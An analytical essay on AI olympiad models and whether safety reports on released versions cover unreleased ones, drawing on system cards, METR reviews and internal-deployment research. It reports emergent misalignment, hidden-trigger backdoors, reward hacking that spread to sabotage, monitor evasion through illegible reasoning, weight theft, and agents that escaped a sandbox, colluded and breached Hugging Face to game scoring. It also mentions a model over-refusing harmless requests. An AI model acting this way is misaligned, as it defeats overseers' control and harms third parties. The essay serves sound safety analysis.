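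Anthropic's test provided the reliability figure that was missing in 2025. Opus 5 wrote four independent solutions to each problem, and the AI graders judged all 24 correct. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, which Anthropic had specified beforehand, and gave each 7 out of 7.

NVIDIA's entry best shows what winning a gold medal can require. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that three versions of the Nemotron model wrote 384 proof attempts per problem in the first round. Two of the versions then each judged every attempt eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts were favourable. Otherwise it revised the best attempts and tried again. The whole competition run used about 4,800 GPU-hours and generated 2.31 billion tokens, though the system had found all six of its submitted proofs within the first 1,464 GPU-hours.

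Both the system's own verifier and a separate jury of models estimated its score at about 32, two points above the official mark. The difference came entirely from problems 3 and 6, where they gave the proofs more credit than the official graders, who awarded one point for each. Automated grading of proofs had improved enough for the system to win gold, but it was least reliable on the hardest problems.

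AI results in programming contests also improved. OpenAI's system finished behind five students at the 2025 informatics olympiad. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that an AI system competing live in 2026 scored 535.4, while the best human scored 498.27.

These results suggest that in contest mathematics, the companies were at most a year ahead of public models in July 2025, but they do not show that such leads have disappeared. When mathematicians tested AI on research problems in a pilot round in February 2026, the companies' internal efforts vastly outperformed their public models, according to Scientific American. Little was known about how the internal efforts worked. The organisers tightened the rules for the next round, and only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to take part.

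### From contest scores to dangerous capabilities

A gain in mathematics matters for safety mainly if the model also improves at biology, hacking or AI research. There is good evidence that ability carries over between school-level sciences. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, the scaffold that solved the mathematics problems with GPT-5.6 Sol also earned full marks in the physics and informatics olympiads and 97.2 out of 100 in chemistry. *ScienceArena* (2026) compared models on thirteen olympiad-style exams. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average in each of physics, chemistry and biology, though GPT-5.5 led on the four exams from 2026.

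A model's results can vary widely even within mathematics. The public version of Deep Think, which won only bronze on the 2025 olympiad, set a record on FrontierMath, a set of problems that range up to research level. It solved 29% of the problems in the three main tiers and 10% in the hardest tier, but got a grade-school word problem wrong. Epoch AI found that its success on FrontierMath was weakly correlated with how much precision (-0.24) or background knowledge (-0.22) a problem demanded, falling as those demands rose. The correlation with how much creativity a problem demanded was only -0.09.

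Doing well on a biology exam is also very different from being able to make a weapon. The Opus 5 card allows a more direct comparison because it reports an olympiad score and dangerous-capability results for the same model. Opus 5 did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, at mathematics, at hacking and on automated tests related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking and attributes any such skill to general improvement. These results are what one would expect if a better mathematics score indicated a more capable model overall.

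Opus 5 matched or beat another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, on a number of general benchmarks but was substantially worse at exploiting software vulnerabilities. The two models were about equal on the automated biological and chemical tests, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in this area. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 could not replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. Despite its perfect olympiad score, Opus 5 was also "not close to substituting" for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers.

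This model shows that a system can get a perfect mathematics score and still fall below its developer's most serious thresholds, and that even biology benchmarks may not determine a model's level of biological risk. However, one model from one developer cannot establish how strongly these abilities correlate.

The type of advance also matters. Hasan and colleagues used the AutoFyn loop for security work and found more than 150 vulnerabilities in thirteen software projects. They submitted 43 reports, and the projects' maintainers had confirmed 16 of them. A computer can test whether an attack on a program works, so developers could already train models on hacking with clear-cut rewards. OpenAI's claimed progress on hard-to-verify tasks would probably make more difference in planning AI research or troubleshooting a biological experiment, where feedback is slow and depends partly on judgement.

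In July 2025, an outsider could reasonably have guessed that OpenAI's experimental model was more capable than its public models in several areas, some of them dangerous, but could not have known whether it crossed any particular threshold. GPT-5 scored only 16 points in MathArena's test, yet OpenAI gave it a precautionary High label for biological and chemical risk. This suggests that the experimental model would have been a strong candidate for the same label if its abilities were as general as OpenAI said.

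## Whether a safety report on one version covers another

Google and OpenAI both published safety documents for related models within three weeks of announcing their olympiad results. Google's covered the version of Deep Think it released on 1 August 2025, and OpenAI's covered GPT-5. If the findings also held for the contest models, the lack of separate documents for those models would matter much less.

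### The Deep Think card

Google called the released Deep Think a variation of the model that had won gold. The released version was faster than the gold version, which could reason for hours about a problem, but it reached only bronze level. Google also gave the gold version to a small group of mathematicians and academics outside the company.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) covers only the released version. Google does not name the gold version or report any test of it in the card's twenty pages. The two versions probably shared much of their training, because the card's description of training closely matches Google's July description of its olympiad entry, including the curated solutions to mathematics problems. But readers can only infer this by comparing the two descriptions.

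The card is still useful for judging the gold version because it shows what happened the last time Google moved from one Gemini 2.5 model to a stronger one. Deep Think scored almost twice as high on the olympiad with a single answer per problem as Gemini 2.5 Pro had with the best of 32 answers. Google ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests on Deep Think because of what it called "exceptional differences" from the Pro models it had tested before.

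The tests measure how close a model is to a "critical capability level", the point at which it may pose a significant risk of severe harm without suitable safeguards. Google sets an early warning threshold below each level.

| Area | Deep Think's results | Compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Substantial help with some stages of an attack | More detailed and sometimes more accurate answers | Early warning threshold reached; critical level undecided |
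| Hacking | Solved all 13 medium challenges and 3 of 13 hard ones | Somewhat better | Early warning threshold reached, as with Pro; critical level not reached |
| AI research | Average of 0.96 on research tasks, relative to a human-written solution | Broadly similar | Below the early warning threshold |
| Evading human control | Solved 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges | Somewhat better overall | Critical level not reached |

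The CBRN finding rests mainly on the judgement of fifteen experts, eight from Google and seven from outside it. They worked through attack scenarios as someone with few resources and estimated how much the model would raise the chance of success. They thought it helped substantially more than web search with some stages. It did not consistently get an attacker past all the main obstacles, and outside testers found errors in its answers that only an expert would notice. Google released the model with extra safeguards while it studied whether the model had reached the critical level.

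If Google had skipped these tests and assumed that Pro's results still applied, it would have been right about hacking, AI research and evading control, but wrong about weapons, one of the most dangerous areas. This is one comparison within one family of models, but it is the most direct evidence available on how far safety findings carry over when a model gets much better at olympiad problems.

Deep Think and Pro also differed in ordinary behaviour. On Google's automated tests, Deep Think broke the content rules for text 16.3 percentage points less often than Pro, but scored 9.9 points worse at following instructions while staying safe. Google attributed the lower score to the model refusing too many harmless requests.

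The gold version was stronger still, and a stronger version can usually do whatever a weaker one can, so the card's CBRN warning very probably applied to it too. The card's reassuring findings are less informative about the gold version. Deep Think failed ten of the thirteen hard hacking challenges, but a version that thinks for hours might have solved some of those ten. It might also have solved none, since earlier gains in mathematics had made little difference to hacking ability.

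Google describes filters, rate limits, usage monitoring and the power to close accounts as safeguards for the released product. It does not describe what safeguards applied to the mathematicians who had the gold version. This is a small gap, because a few academics are unlikely to be building weapons, but a reader of the card would not know that those users existed.

Google DeepMind disclosed a much smaller difference between the version of Deep Think it tested for dangerous capabilities and the one it released. The tested version was a preliminary implementation with a slightly different prompt and different settings for handling long answers. The company stated that it did not believe these changes meaningfully affected the assessment. A similar two-sentence note could have addressed the gold version, at least if the main difference was thinking time.

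### GPT-5 and later OpenAI models

OpenAI's card for GPT-5 lists the models it covers: a fast model, a reasoning model, smaller versions of each, and the "pro" setting. It does not list the olympiad model. There is also less reason than in Google's case to assume that the two models were closely related, since Hsu had said that GPT-5 did not use the new methods.

One decision in the card bears on contest models. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations for the pro setting, in which GPT-5 does more work in parallel, because it considered the results for the ordinary reasoning model "strong proxies". This seems reasonable for refusals, since extra parallel computation should not make a model much more likely to write threats. The argument would be weaker for hacking, where more computation can turn a rare success into a reliable one.

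OpenAI's released models eventually reached the level of its July 2025 olympiad model, though the date depends on the test. GPT-5 reached it only with Huang and Yang's scaffold, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached it on the 2026 problems in OpenAI's own coding agent. An equal or better score does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol descends from the olympiad model. A later system card would cover the olympiad model only if OpenAI identified that model in it and explained what had changed in between.

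### The dispute over o1

OpenAI had already run into this problem with a model it did release. On 5 December 2024 it launched o1, the full version of a reasoning model that had been available as a preview since September. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, pointed out that o1 did worse than the preview in many ways on OpenAI's own benchmarks. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint (a version saved before training was complete). Roon said the released o1 was better, and was not sure why OpenAI had not communicated this properly.

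Mowshowitz recounts this exchange in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* and argues that testing a weaker model defeated the purpose of the card. OpenAI was supposed to check whether o1 had dangerous capabilities before releasing it, but published the weaker model's results under o1's name. Roon's defence was that the tests were meant to certify that models were not dangerous, not to show off what they could do. But a test on a weaker version is poor evidence that a stronger one is not dangerous. Mowshowitz also asked OpenAI which results applied to o1 and which to o1 pro, a more powerful setting, and had no substantive answer two days later.

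Before the evaluations, the PDF of OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) warns only that exact results for the model in production may vary slightly. The web version (OpenAI, 2024) lists two checkpoints there. It says OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests and external red teaming (attempts by outsiders to provoke harmful behaviour) on the "near-final" checkpoint, and most of the other safety tests, including those on refusals, on the version it released. OpenAI seems to have added this after the complaints.

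Mowshowitz's title overstates the problem, because much of the card was about o1. But OpenAI used the older checkpoint to test for help with weapons and hacking, where underestimating a model matters most.

OpenAI accepted these results on the grounds that the base model had stayed the same and later training had only improved how well o1 followed instructions and used the required formats. Those improvements can be significant for a model that has to use tools. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, also tested o1 and estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including cases where the model used its tools incorrectly, according to the system card as quoted by Mowshowitz. If a model is failing because it misuses its tools, better format-following could raise its score on a hacking test without teaching it anything about hacking.

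The card has the same problem in its section on written reasoning. OpenAI used a second model to look for signs of deception there, and reports that it flagged 0.17% of o1's responses. A few lines earlier, OpenAI says those responses came from o1-preview. But according to the card's list of checkpoints, the tests of written reasoning were run on the released o1. The discrepancy may be harmless, but it shows how easily a finding about one version can be reported under another's name.

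OpenAI's later *o3-mini System Card* is clearer about which version each result came from. It states that OpenAI used the near-final version only for red teaming and two persuasion tests involving people. All other results came from the launched model. The card again gives the shared base model as a reason for carrying over the older results.

### When test results carry over

OpenAI's case for o1 rested on two versions that differed very little. More generally, a developer can reuse test results with some confidence if the two versions have the same base model and later training, they use similar amounts of test-time compute, and the second adds no important capability. The contest models may not have met several of these conditions.

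Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pre-training, so tests of one version's knowledge of viruses or software should be a fair guide to that of another version with the same base model. Google's olympiad entry and the released Deep Think very probably shared a base model. OpenAI did not identify the base model of its experimental system, so outsiders could not tell whether that system had more knowledge of biology than GPT-5.

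The later training certainly differed in OpenAI's case, since GPT-5 did not use the new techniques. Google described the training of its two versions in similar terms, but the amount of training could still have been very different, because a developer can run the same method ten times longer and describe it the same way.

Test-time compute can change a result even if the model is identical. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a hacking task on any one attempt. A tester who runs it ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing no success (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), while someone who runs it 200 times has about a 98% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98).

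These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is optimistic, because a model often repeats the same mistake. They also assume that someone can recognise the successful attempt. This is usually easy in hacking, because the attacker either gets into the system or doesn't, but checking a laboratory protocol may take weeks. Heavy use of test-time compute should therefore worry testers more in hacking than in biology, unless the model is also good at judging its own work, as the olympiad models seemed to be.

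Google DeepMind partly allowed for this. It gave Deep Think ten attempts at each challenge in one set of hard hacking challenges and fifty at each in another, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. But a contest system may make hundreds of attempts at one problem, as NVIDIA's did in 2026, and compare them before it answers. Neither company disclosed how many attempts its 2025 entrants made.

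The condition about new capabilities is the hardest to check, because a developer may need to run the tests to find out whether they are necessary. A contest result provides rough evidence of new capabilities. If a company announces that a model can do something no earlier model could, that is a reason to doubt that the old test results still apply.

Developers can address this by limiting in advance which models a safety report covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also applied its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models, but only within a specified scope. Anthropic's February 2026 report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the February report therefore did not apply to the stronger Claude Mythos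 Preview. METR thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion even for the models it did cover.

Both olympiad models were better at mathematics than their companies' public models, so neither would have fallen within a limit of "this capable or less" based on those public models.

### Why behaviour may change too

If a strong model cannot do something, a weaker version of it probably cannot either. But capability does not predict behaviour in this way. A more capable model may be more or less honest than its predecessor, and a small amount of training can determine which.

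*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 examples of an assistant providing code with security flaws without warning the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. When the researchers asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

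In the same study, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code was not enough by itself to cause the problem. The first model seems to have become misaligned because it learned to deceive someone who had asked for help, and generalised from that to a harmful character.

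They also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It was misaligned when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise. An evaluator who did not know the phrase could have tested the model at length and found nothing wrong.

Training a model to write correct proofs is very different from training it to write flawed code. The later paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, studied training closer to what AI companies do. The researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that Anthropic had used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to do worse things that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious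 users and trying to sabotage the code of a safety research project.

Standard safety training then made that model behave well in ordinary conversations, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. A company that repeated only its conversational tests on a new variant could therefore get the same good scores as before and miss the remaining misbehaviour.

Grading may connect this to the olympiad models. OpenAI said that it made progress in rewarding work that is hard to check. If a grader sometimes accepts bad proofs, training can reward a model for proofs that only look right, and the model can learn to fool the grader. Better grading would reduce that incentive. There is no evidence that this happened with the contest models, and the available evidence weakly suggests that it didn't, since the submitted proofs appear to be correct and OpenAI's model admitted that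 it could not solve problem 6.

Misalignment of this kind is also fairly easy to reverse, at least in small experiments. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. This is reassuring about released models, which get a lot of such training, but an experimental model may have had much less. A good result for a released model is therefore weaker evidence about a research version than it looks, even if the research version came first and the two share a base model.

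### The style of OpenAI's proofs

The proofs OpenAI posted gave outsiders their only direct view of how the experimental model wrote. They read like the notes mathematicians often write for themselves, in clipped phrases with many of the usual connecting words missing. Training is a simpler explanation for this style than a fault in the model, because a grader that checks only whether a proof is correct gives the model no reason to write well.

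The style does raise a question about monitoring. Models such as o1 write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers read it, or have another model read it, to look for deception. In the o1 card, OpenAI contrasted this with inspecting a model's internal activity, which it described as blocks of illegible numbers. It also said researchers did not yet know whether the written reasoning accurately reflects what the model is doing.

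OpenAI monitored o1's reasoning with another language model, GPT-4o, which matched the correct label on 92% of a small set of examples. The monitor depended on the reasoning being in reasonably plain language. If long training on hard problems had pushed the olympiad model's reasoning towards private shorthand, the monitor might have been less accurate, and OpenAI could not have assumed that the 92% figure still applied.

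The published proofs cannot show whether the model's reasoning became harder to monitor. They are final answers, and the reasoning behind them may have been clearer or much more obscure. Terse text can also be easy to monitor, since a second model may have no trouble reading sentences that omit words like "the". To find out, OpenAI would have had to hide known problems in the model's reasoning and count how many its monitors found.

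### When a model is safe because it is weak

Many conclusions in system cards depend on an inability argument, safety researchers' term for the argument that a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause the harm in question. Google relied on one when it concluded that Deep Think had not reached the company's critical level for hacking, because the model still struggled with the challenges that most resembled real attacks. Google used the same type of argument for its conclusions about AI research and evading human control.

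These arguments are attractive because they do not require anyone to know a model's goals or whether its safeguards will hold. If a model cannot plan an attack, it doesn't matter much whether it would refuse to. But the arguments stop applying as models improve.

The CBRN part of the Google DeepMind card is an example of this. Google explains that its multiple-choice questions cover some of the knowledge an attacker would need, so a model that fails them is less likely to be able to cause severe harm. Deep Think did better than any earlier Gemini model on all of these benchmarks. Google could no longer rule out that the model had reached the critical level, so it argued instead that its filters and monitoring would prevent misuse.

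A year later, safety arguments still relied heavily on models' inability to cause harm. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, and the first claim in its argument about misalignment is that they are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without being noticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

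This review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Still, if outside experts with access to unpublished material trusted a model mostly because it was weak, their main reason for trusting it doesn't apply when a company announces a much stronger one.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November, after much more extensive access to Anthropic's data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. This suggests that the remaining safety margin may be small. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its misalignment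 argument that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

An olympiad medal does not refute every argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, as the limits of Claude Opus 5 in weapons work and AI research show. The medal weakens such an argument most when the announced skill is close to the dangerous one. Reasoning carefully through many steps and catching its own mistakes would help a model find software flaws or run AI experiments, and OpenAI was advertising progress in both of those reasoning skills.

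In July 2025, OpenAI could have replaced the inability argument with evidence about the model's behaviour or its safeguards, but it published neither. Outsiders' main reason to think the model was safe was that almost nobody could use it.

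## How a model that is never released can cause harm

Keeping a model private prevents one large class of harm, because outsiders cannot ask it for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* accepts this but argues that companies' safety policies rely too heavily on testing before release. The main danger from a car or a toy is to the customer, so testing it before sale is early enough. But a powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, and some of those harms could occur without a release.

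### Theft

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough computing power can run the model. METR points out that this makes training harder to reverse than release. A company can withdraw a public model, or tell its staff to stop using an internal one, but someone could still steal the weights. The thief would then be able to run the model without the filters, usage monitoring and account bans that a company puts around a product.

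Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, open with OpenAI's olympiad model as an example of a system the public cannot use. They argue that a rival country would gain most from stealing models like this one, since a released model is already months old. Two incidents they cite suggest that companies are vulnerable. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned about how its researchers design models, and in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. They do not report stolen weights in either case. They also note that Google describes its security for Gemini 2.5, the family its contest entries came from, as aligned with level 2 of a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. The scale runs from level 1, which is enough to deter hobbyists, to level 5, which should withstand the most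 capable attackers in the world.

Secrecy offers some protection against theft, as METR concedes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave up part of that protection when they announced their medals, because they told potential thieves that they had models worth stealing. But a stolen copy of OpenAI's olympiad model would have been less useful than the announcement implied, because its score also depended on hours of computation and on however OpenAI combined its attempts, and because public models caught up with it in contest mathematics within about a year.

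### Misuse by staff

An employee might misuse a powerful model for ideological or practical reasons. Staff may have access to a model long before its release, so tests just before release can come too late to prevent this. Apollo Research notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it.

Employees may also have access to versions the public never gets. Developers experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An employee who can write a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, could direct it to act in the employee's own interest. Limiting access means fewer people could do this, but Apollo points out that it may also weaken oversight of those who still have access.

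Apollo's most extreme concern is that a small group could use a vastly superior private model to carry out a coup. The 2025 contest models were nowhere near capable of that. Apollo's closest real example of a manipulated system prompt is from a public chatbot, xAI's Grok 3, which was reportedly instructed at one point to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Staff misuse has less public evidence behind it than the other dangers, but it would also be the hardest for outsiders to detect.

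### Agents with access to company systems

An agent, a model that can run programs and take other actions itself, can cause harm without a person acting on its answers. An agent that runs AI experiments needs access to computing power, the company's code and probably the internet, and Apollo warns that it might also be able to change the software that trains or monitors it. METR warns that an agent pursuing a goal its developer did not intend could sabotage research or copy its own weights to an outside computer. According to METR, such risks could arise even during training, before anyone has used the model.

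In early 2025 this was mostly reasoning about the future. Apollo acknowledged that there was no public evidence about what permissions companies gave their internal systems. Outsiders are also unlikely to notice when an internal system goes wrong. Kwon and Casper argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that problems with a public system become visible and companies often fix them, whereas internal use produces no such signals.

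### Effects on later models

A company can use one model to help build the next by having it write training code, generate training examples, or grade the new model's answers. Any flaw in the first model may then reach the second. Delaney and Acharya cite a 2023 study in which researchers manipulated a model's output by planting as few as 100 bad examples in its training data. Charnock and colleagues cite research on how models can pass on behavioural traits through hidden signals in data. Apollo describes a rogue employee who tampers with a training run so that a hidden loyalty to that employee survives from one generation of models to the next.

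In this way, an unreleased model could affect the public through a product that has its own system card. The tests behind that card might catch the problem, but a model with a hidden trigger, like the one Betley and colleagues built, could pass them.

The olympiad model's known connection to later products is fairly weak. OpenAI planned to reuse its curated mathematical data, but Brown did not say whether it would also train later models on proofs the olympiad model wrote.

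### When a model counts as internally deployed

Apollo's definition of internal deployment depends on who can use a model, while Charnock and colleagues' definition depends on whether the model does privileged work. If OpenAI's olympiad model only ever solved contest problems, without tools, Apollo's definition would still cover it when read literally, because only a few employees had access. Apollo also lists experimenting with a system's new abilities as one purpose of internal access.

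Charnock and colleagues would class this model as unreleased, because solving olympiad problems does not shape the company's research or infrastructure. They treat unreleased models as a separate problem from models that do, and give theft as an example of a risk specific to them. The capabilities of the most advanced secret models are hard to assess, so it is also hard to assess what someone could do with a stolen one.

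If a colleague then asks the same model to write code for a training run, or uses its proofs as training data, the model can affect its successors. Internal deployment begins at that point under Charnock and colleagues' definition, but nothing changes under Apollo's. The first definition follows the risk more closely here. Charnock and colleagues think a model that only its developer can use is very likely to end up doing such work.

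Their definition works less well for a model being tested. Such a model is not doing privileged work, even if the test involves tools and thousands of copies of the model. Yet the clearest case so far of an unreleased model causing harm happened during a test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its infrastructure. Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the agents. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They had escaped while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment designed to isolate them from the internet.

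METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the main independent account of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

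No human had told the agents to do this. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up in the agents' messages were among those 198. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat and worked out the expected answers within hours. Their written reasoning shows that they then expected the scoring system to check how they had got those answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version ran no such check, so the agents could have got full marks days earlier by submitting the answers they already had.

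More than 90% of the agents that were already exchanging messages joined the attack, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. Some agents refused.

METR attributes about 95% of the agents to a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI's first announcement called the main model "pre-release", which suggested that customers would eventually get it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) and Willison both quoted the phrase. Within about a week, OpenAI was describing the model as never intended for release, according to The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*. Only a small number of staff had used it, for internal research. GPT-5.6 Sol was also running in a non-public form, with the filters that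 normally block hacking requests switched off by OpenAI.

OpenAI had safeguards that might have stopped the attack but did not apply them to these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that automated monitors were already reading the models' reasoning in many of the company's main training runs and in most internal coding work. With hindsight, OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An internal team had also seen warning signs in late May, when it noticed an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant these signs were.

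The behaviour had begun in May, during training. METR had warned in 2025 that this might happen. In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents probed the systems around them more and more often, and the training process sometimes rewarded them for it.

OpenAI had already begun deriving other models from the main model by the time of the incident, since it halted work on them on 25 July. METR's inquiry did not cover whether the main model might have contributed indirectly to products, for instance by generating training data. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model used material left over from the earlier activity to regain control of part of OpenAI's systems. This second model was from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release, but had different post-training.

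Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, a short time to investigate such a complicated event. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they had were extremely long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from METR's account, and it withheld some details of how it had trained and used the model. These limits mostly affect METR's findings about the details of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI confirms the break-in and the research model's leading role, and it had little reason to exaggerate either.

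### How far the comparison goes

OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model could not have done anything like this during the contest because, by OpenAI's account, it wrote proofs without tools or internet access. The 2026 agents had computers and were tasked with breaking into software, and many ran for days. OpenAI had trained the main model behind them to be persistent and to work with other agents.

The olympiad model eventually gave up on problem 6, whereas the 2026 agents rarely gave up. This may reflect a real difference in behaviour, but the olympiad model could only try another proof. An agent with tools has many more ways to cheat, so the result on problem 6 is weak evidence of what the olympiad model would have done with tools.

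The model had to work without tools in the contest, but that limit was not necessarily permanent. At the ICPC in September, OpenAI's system could run code in an isolated environment, and that system probably included this model or a closely related one. OpenAI's 2026 tests also relied on isolation. The 2025 model was probably much worse at hacking than the models in those tests, and so less likely to escape, but OpenAI published no test of its hacking ability.

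There is still a reasonable case that a research prototype with few users and little access poses little risk. Apollo partly supports this view, writing that small, specialised systems are usually less likely to cause severe harm inside a company, with exceptions such as models that monitor other models. But this may not apply to OpenAI's olympiad model, which the company promoted as general-purpose. A better argument is that the model had few opportunities to do damage. If a handful of researchers only ever ran it on mathematics problems in a closed environment, the main remaining danger was that someone would steal it.

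Calling a model a "research prototype" does not establish any of this. OpenAI also described the model behind the Hugging Face break-in as a research prototype, and few employees used that one either. It was dangerous because of what it could reach, how many copies were running and how little OpenAI was monitoring them.

The risk from the olympiad model depends on whether it could run code or reach a network during training and testing, and whether anyone monitored it. It also depends on how many employees could use the model, whether it would have refused a harmful request, whether its code or proofs went into later models, and how well OpenAI protected the weights. If the model stayed in a closed environment and OpenAI guarded the weights well, its gold medal was little cause for concern. If employees were using it to write training code by August 2025, it was already helping to shape OpenAI's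 next models, and any flaws in its behaviour could have affected the people who later used them.

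## What company policies promise about unreleased models, and what companies have published

When OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their contest results, both had safety frameworks that called for dangerous-capability tests on at least some unreleased models. Neither framework required the company to publish results for a model it kept private, so neither company broke a promise by not publishing a system card. It is less clear whether the frameworks required the companies to test the contest models.

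### OpenAI's rules in 2025

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, was in force during both contests. It covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It applies only to severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous biological agent.

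Before a deployment that the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated tests and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads the report and can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials by outsiders. If the model has crossed a threshold, a second report sets out the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Both reports are internal, though employees can ask for a summary of the results.

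Whether the framework applies to a contest model depends on which deployments it covers. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, but that would have allowed OpenAI to wait until the olympiad model was near release. They also include any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally. OpenAI will also choose a version to test during development if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

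OpenAI's olympiad model does not clearly fall under the rule on internal agents. It wrote proofs without tools, and most people would not call several copies of a model working on one proof an agent. OpenAI implied in its publicity that the model was a substantial advance, but later evidence was more mixed. The rule also requires a deployment, and the framework's main text does not say whether entering a contest counts as one. If only a few researchers used the model, and only to solve sets of problems, OpenAI could reasonably have decided that the rule did not apply.

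The case that OpenAI's policy covered its unreleased models was stronger by September, because the company's ICPC system could compile and test its own code. The case would have been stronger still if OpenAI's engineers were using the experimental model as a coding agent, but there is no public evidence that they were.

The rule on models in development might also have applied. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had outlined extra safeguards in June 2025 because its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, so a more capable model in July was an obvious candidate for early testing. But the decision depended on OpenAI's own forecasts, which it did not publish.

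A model that OpenAI rates High must have strong security controls during development to protect its weights from theft. OpenAI must also protect against misalignment before it deploys a model with High hacking ability at large scale inside the company, but for biology, safeguards against misuse can wait until external deployment.

A practical weakness of these rules is that OpenAI normally learns whether a model is High from its pre-deployment tests, but needs the security controls earlier. The framework partly addresses this by having staff start work on safeguards when a covered system looks likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding.

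If OpenAI did test the olympiad model under the framework, testers were supposed to use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses. A quick test with short answers would not have been enough for a model that could work for hours. The framework also treats any single round of tests as a lower limit on what a model can do.

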